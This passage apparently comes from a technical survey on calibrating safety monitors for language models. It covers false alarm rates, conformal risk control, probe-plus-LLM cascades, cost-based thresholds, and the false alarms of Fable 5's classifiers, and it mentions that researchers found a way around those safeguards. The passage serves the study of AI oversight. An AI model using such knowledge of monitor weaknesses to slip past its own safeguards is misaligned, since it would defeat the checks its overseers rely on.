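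An average false positive rate can also hide differences between groups of tasks. At the 5% setting, the AgentDojo text monitor had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Both of its false alarms occurred there, though two alarms are very little evidence. An operator who cares about such differences could require the rate to stay below the limit for every group of tasks, but would need enough benign cases from each group to measure it.

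Activations can still improve alarms. Adding them to the text monitor raised the true positive rate at the 5% setting from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR, but added nothing on AgentDojo. Gao also trained a LASR monitor to separate cases at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

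The four settings use different models and targets, and Gao did not choose them at random, so the audit can't estimate how often activation monitors fail in general. It also did not measure the costs of review or interruption.

### Conformal risk control

Gao's thresholds come with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below the limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare a guarantee of this kind with a weaker one called conformal risk control, which limits the rate only on average. Suppose F of the n benign calibration cases score above a threshold. The operator picks the lowest threshold for which

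(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted false positive rate. The reasoning is that a new benign case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 cases. Its chance of landing among the top F + 1 is therefore (F + 1)/(n + 1), and only there can it trigger an alarm.

With ε = 5% and 99 benign cases, the threshold may produce up to four false alarms among them. The smallest usable sample is 19 cases with no false alarms, whereas 95% confidence requires 59. But the guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. With 19 cases and the highest score as the threshold, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the true false positive rate is above 5%. An operator who will set one threshold and use it for months has good reason to prefer the guarantee with 95% confidence.

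Both methods assume that calibration cases and future cases come from the same distribution, although conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the cases would not change their joint probabilities. Gao's AgentDojo results show how far off a threshold can be when the distributions differ. A model update can suddenly break the assumption, as it did for Shire and Kim's probes. Attackers break it on purpose, but this matters less for false alarms because benign users don't adapt to the monitor.

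Schirmer and colleagues tested the method with scores from separate models that read the text, not with activations. Their monitor checks every step of an answer and raises an alarm at the first bad score. They calibrated on whole answers, so the limit on the false alarm rate accounts for the chance of a false alarm growing with each step. The average false alarm rate stayed within the limit on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

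How much the monitor caught depended on the score. A classifier trained to recognise harm token by token caught nearly all the harmful answers in one collection, while Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught less than 80% in another. For the mathematical solutions, Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the model's own confidence in its words as the score, which takes almost no extra computation. With about 30% of correct solutions flagged, this score caught around half of the wrong ones, compared with over 90% for the separate model. The same procedure can limit missed harms instead of false alarms, but then the calibration data must include labelled harmful cases, and the false alarm rate depends on the score.

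### Cascades

False alarms do less harm in a cascade, where a probe that needs little compute passes uncertain cases to a language model for a second check. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, t₀ and t₁. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is at most t₀ and flags it if the score is at least t₁. If the score falls between the two, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the request.

To choose the two thresholds, they start by sending every case to the language model. They then let the probe decide more and more of the cases with the lowest and highest scores, each time taking the step that adds the least error per call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

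On Kramár and colleagues' weighted measure of error, Flash alone scored 2.04% and the probe alone scored 2.64%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade that sent 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either. They also report a lower error than Flash's at about a fiftieth of its cost, presumably by sending it fewer cases. The error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

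A second check removes fewer false alarms if it makes the same mistakes as the probe. In the example with a million requests, the probe would send 10,089 to the language model. Suppose the language model confirms 90% of the harmful ones, leaving 81 true alarms. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of short benign questions about security. At the lower rate, 30 false alarms would remain and 73% of all alarms would be correct. At the higher rate, 1,409 would remain and 5% would be correct. The benign requests that a cyberattack probe flags are probably more like the security questions, so measuring the second stage on ordinary traffic would overstate the cascade's accuracy.

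A cascade can also use probes instead of language models for its later stages, as in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield et al., 2026). The monitor there classifies clear cases with a simple probe and computes further terms of the same probe only for ambiguous ones.

### Who pays for a false alarm

False alarms burden reviewers if people check every alarm, and users if the system refuses requests automatically. In the example, reviewing all 10,089 alarms at five minutes each would take about 840 hours and find 90 harmful requests. With automatic refusal, 9,999 users with harmless requests would get no answer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the operator's dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

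The best public figures on blocked users come from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. At launch, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. When a safety classifier fires, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic describes these classifiers only as smaller AI systems, so the figures illustrate how false alarms affect users but not the accuracy of activation monitors.

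Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably benign, because a stricter boundary misses fewer harmful ones. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique over 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block.

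Biology users fared worst because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In a small test by seconds0, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 benign exam questions, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The average of 36% is therefore a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate in any of these subjects.

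*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose a broad classifier because a narrower one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August the company rewrote the classifier's written rules to exempt benign uses in detail, then retrained it with new data produced from those rules. Biology queries then triggered a switch to the weaker model about 85% less often. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that new cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company now allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities. Some of the improvement therefore came from changing what counts as a violation. Anthropic said the new safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

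When an agent is working on a task, an alarm can ruin the whole task, not just one answer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, it scored 55.8%, while the same model with the more permissive safeguards for vetted users scored 60.9%. Part of that difference may come from interventions that Anthropic intended rather than from false alarms. Independent testers had similar trouble with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on one test, ProgramBench, the weaker model took over every time.

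False alarms can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

### Putting a price on each error

An operator who can put a value on both kinds of error doesn't need an arbitrary limit such as 5%. Let c be the cost of a false alarm, b the loss that a true alarm prevents, and p the probability that a given request is harmful. An alarm is worth raising if p·b > (1 − p)·c, which means

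p > c / (b + c)

If preventing one attack is worth 1,000 false alarms, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of harm is above about 0.1%. At that ratio, the monitor in the opening example is worth having even though fewer than 1% of its alarms are right, because the 90 attacks it prevents are worth 90,000 false alarms and it raises only 9,999.

A probe's output is usually not the probability p that this rule requires. A probe trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples behaves as if half of all requests were harmful. If the true share is 1 in 10,000, the real odds of harm are about 10,000 times lower than the probe's output implies. For the real odds to reach 1 in 1,000, the probe's odds must be 10 to 1, so the threshold should be 0.91 instead of the usual 0.5.

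The weights that Kramár and colleagues used to set their threshold imply almost exactly this weighting of missed attacks against false alarms, if one request in 10,000 is an attack. They weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. In a million requests, one percentage point of the false positive rate is 9,999 false alarms, while one point of the miss rate is a single missed attack. Despite the tenfold weight, one missed attack therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. False alarms on benign questions about security got a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary traffic because Kramár and colleagues considered occasional mistakes there acceptable, though a security professional might weight them differently.

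### How the kinds of region compare

If the safe region is fitted to benign data, the operator can set the false positive rate without any harmful examples. The operator scores held-out benign cases and moves the boundary until only the permitted share falls outside. However, the operator can't measure detection from benign data alone. A monitor that flags 1% of requests at random has the same false positive rate as an excellent monitor set to 1%, and the operator needs harmful examples to tell them apart.

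Setting the threshold on benign cases works equally well for a probe trained on labels, as it did in Gao's audit. The only advantage of a region fitted to benign cases is that the rest of the monitor doesn't need labels either. With the probe's labels, the operator can also estimate the true positive rate at each threshold, at least for the harms the labels cover. The operator needs that estimate to weigh false alarms against missed harms.

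The two kinds of region also tend to raise false alarms for different users. A benign-fitted region flags whatever is rare in its recordings, such as an uncommon language or subject, even if it is harmless, while a label-fitted region flags benign requests that resemble the harmful examples. For example, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of short benign questions about security and 11.5% of longer benign conversations about security.

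Rules over concepts can spare some of these users by requiring several concepts to be present at once, and GAVEL's false positive rate on subjects close to the harmful ones was under 1%. But errors in a rule's detectors carry over to the rule, and each detector has its own threshold, so many combinations of thresholds give the same overall false positive rate. The calibration methods described here need a single number that can be adjusted to make the monitor steadily stricter. A combined score for the rule, like GAVEL's geometric mean, provides one. When several rules run together, the monitor has to be calibrated on the event that any of them fires, for the same reason that an agent's steps have to count as one task.

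Physical limits and proven regions leave the operator less freedom to set the threshold. Hoxha and colleagues used their statistical guarantee to limit how often the monitor overestimates a safety margin, and accepted whatever false-alarm rate resulted. An engineer can widen a proven box only as far as the proof still holds. If too many benign activations fall outside it, the remaining options are to find a tighter proof, retrain the network or make the fallback practical to use often.
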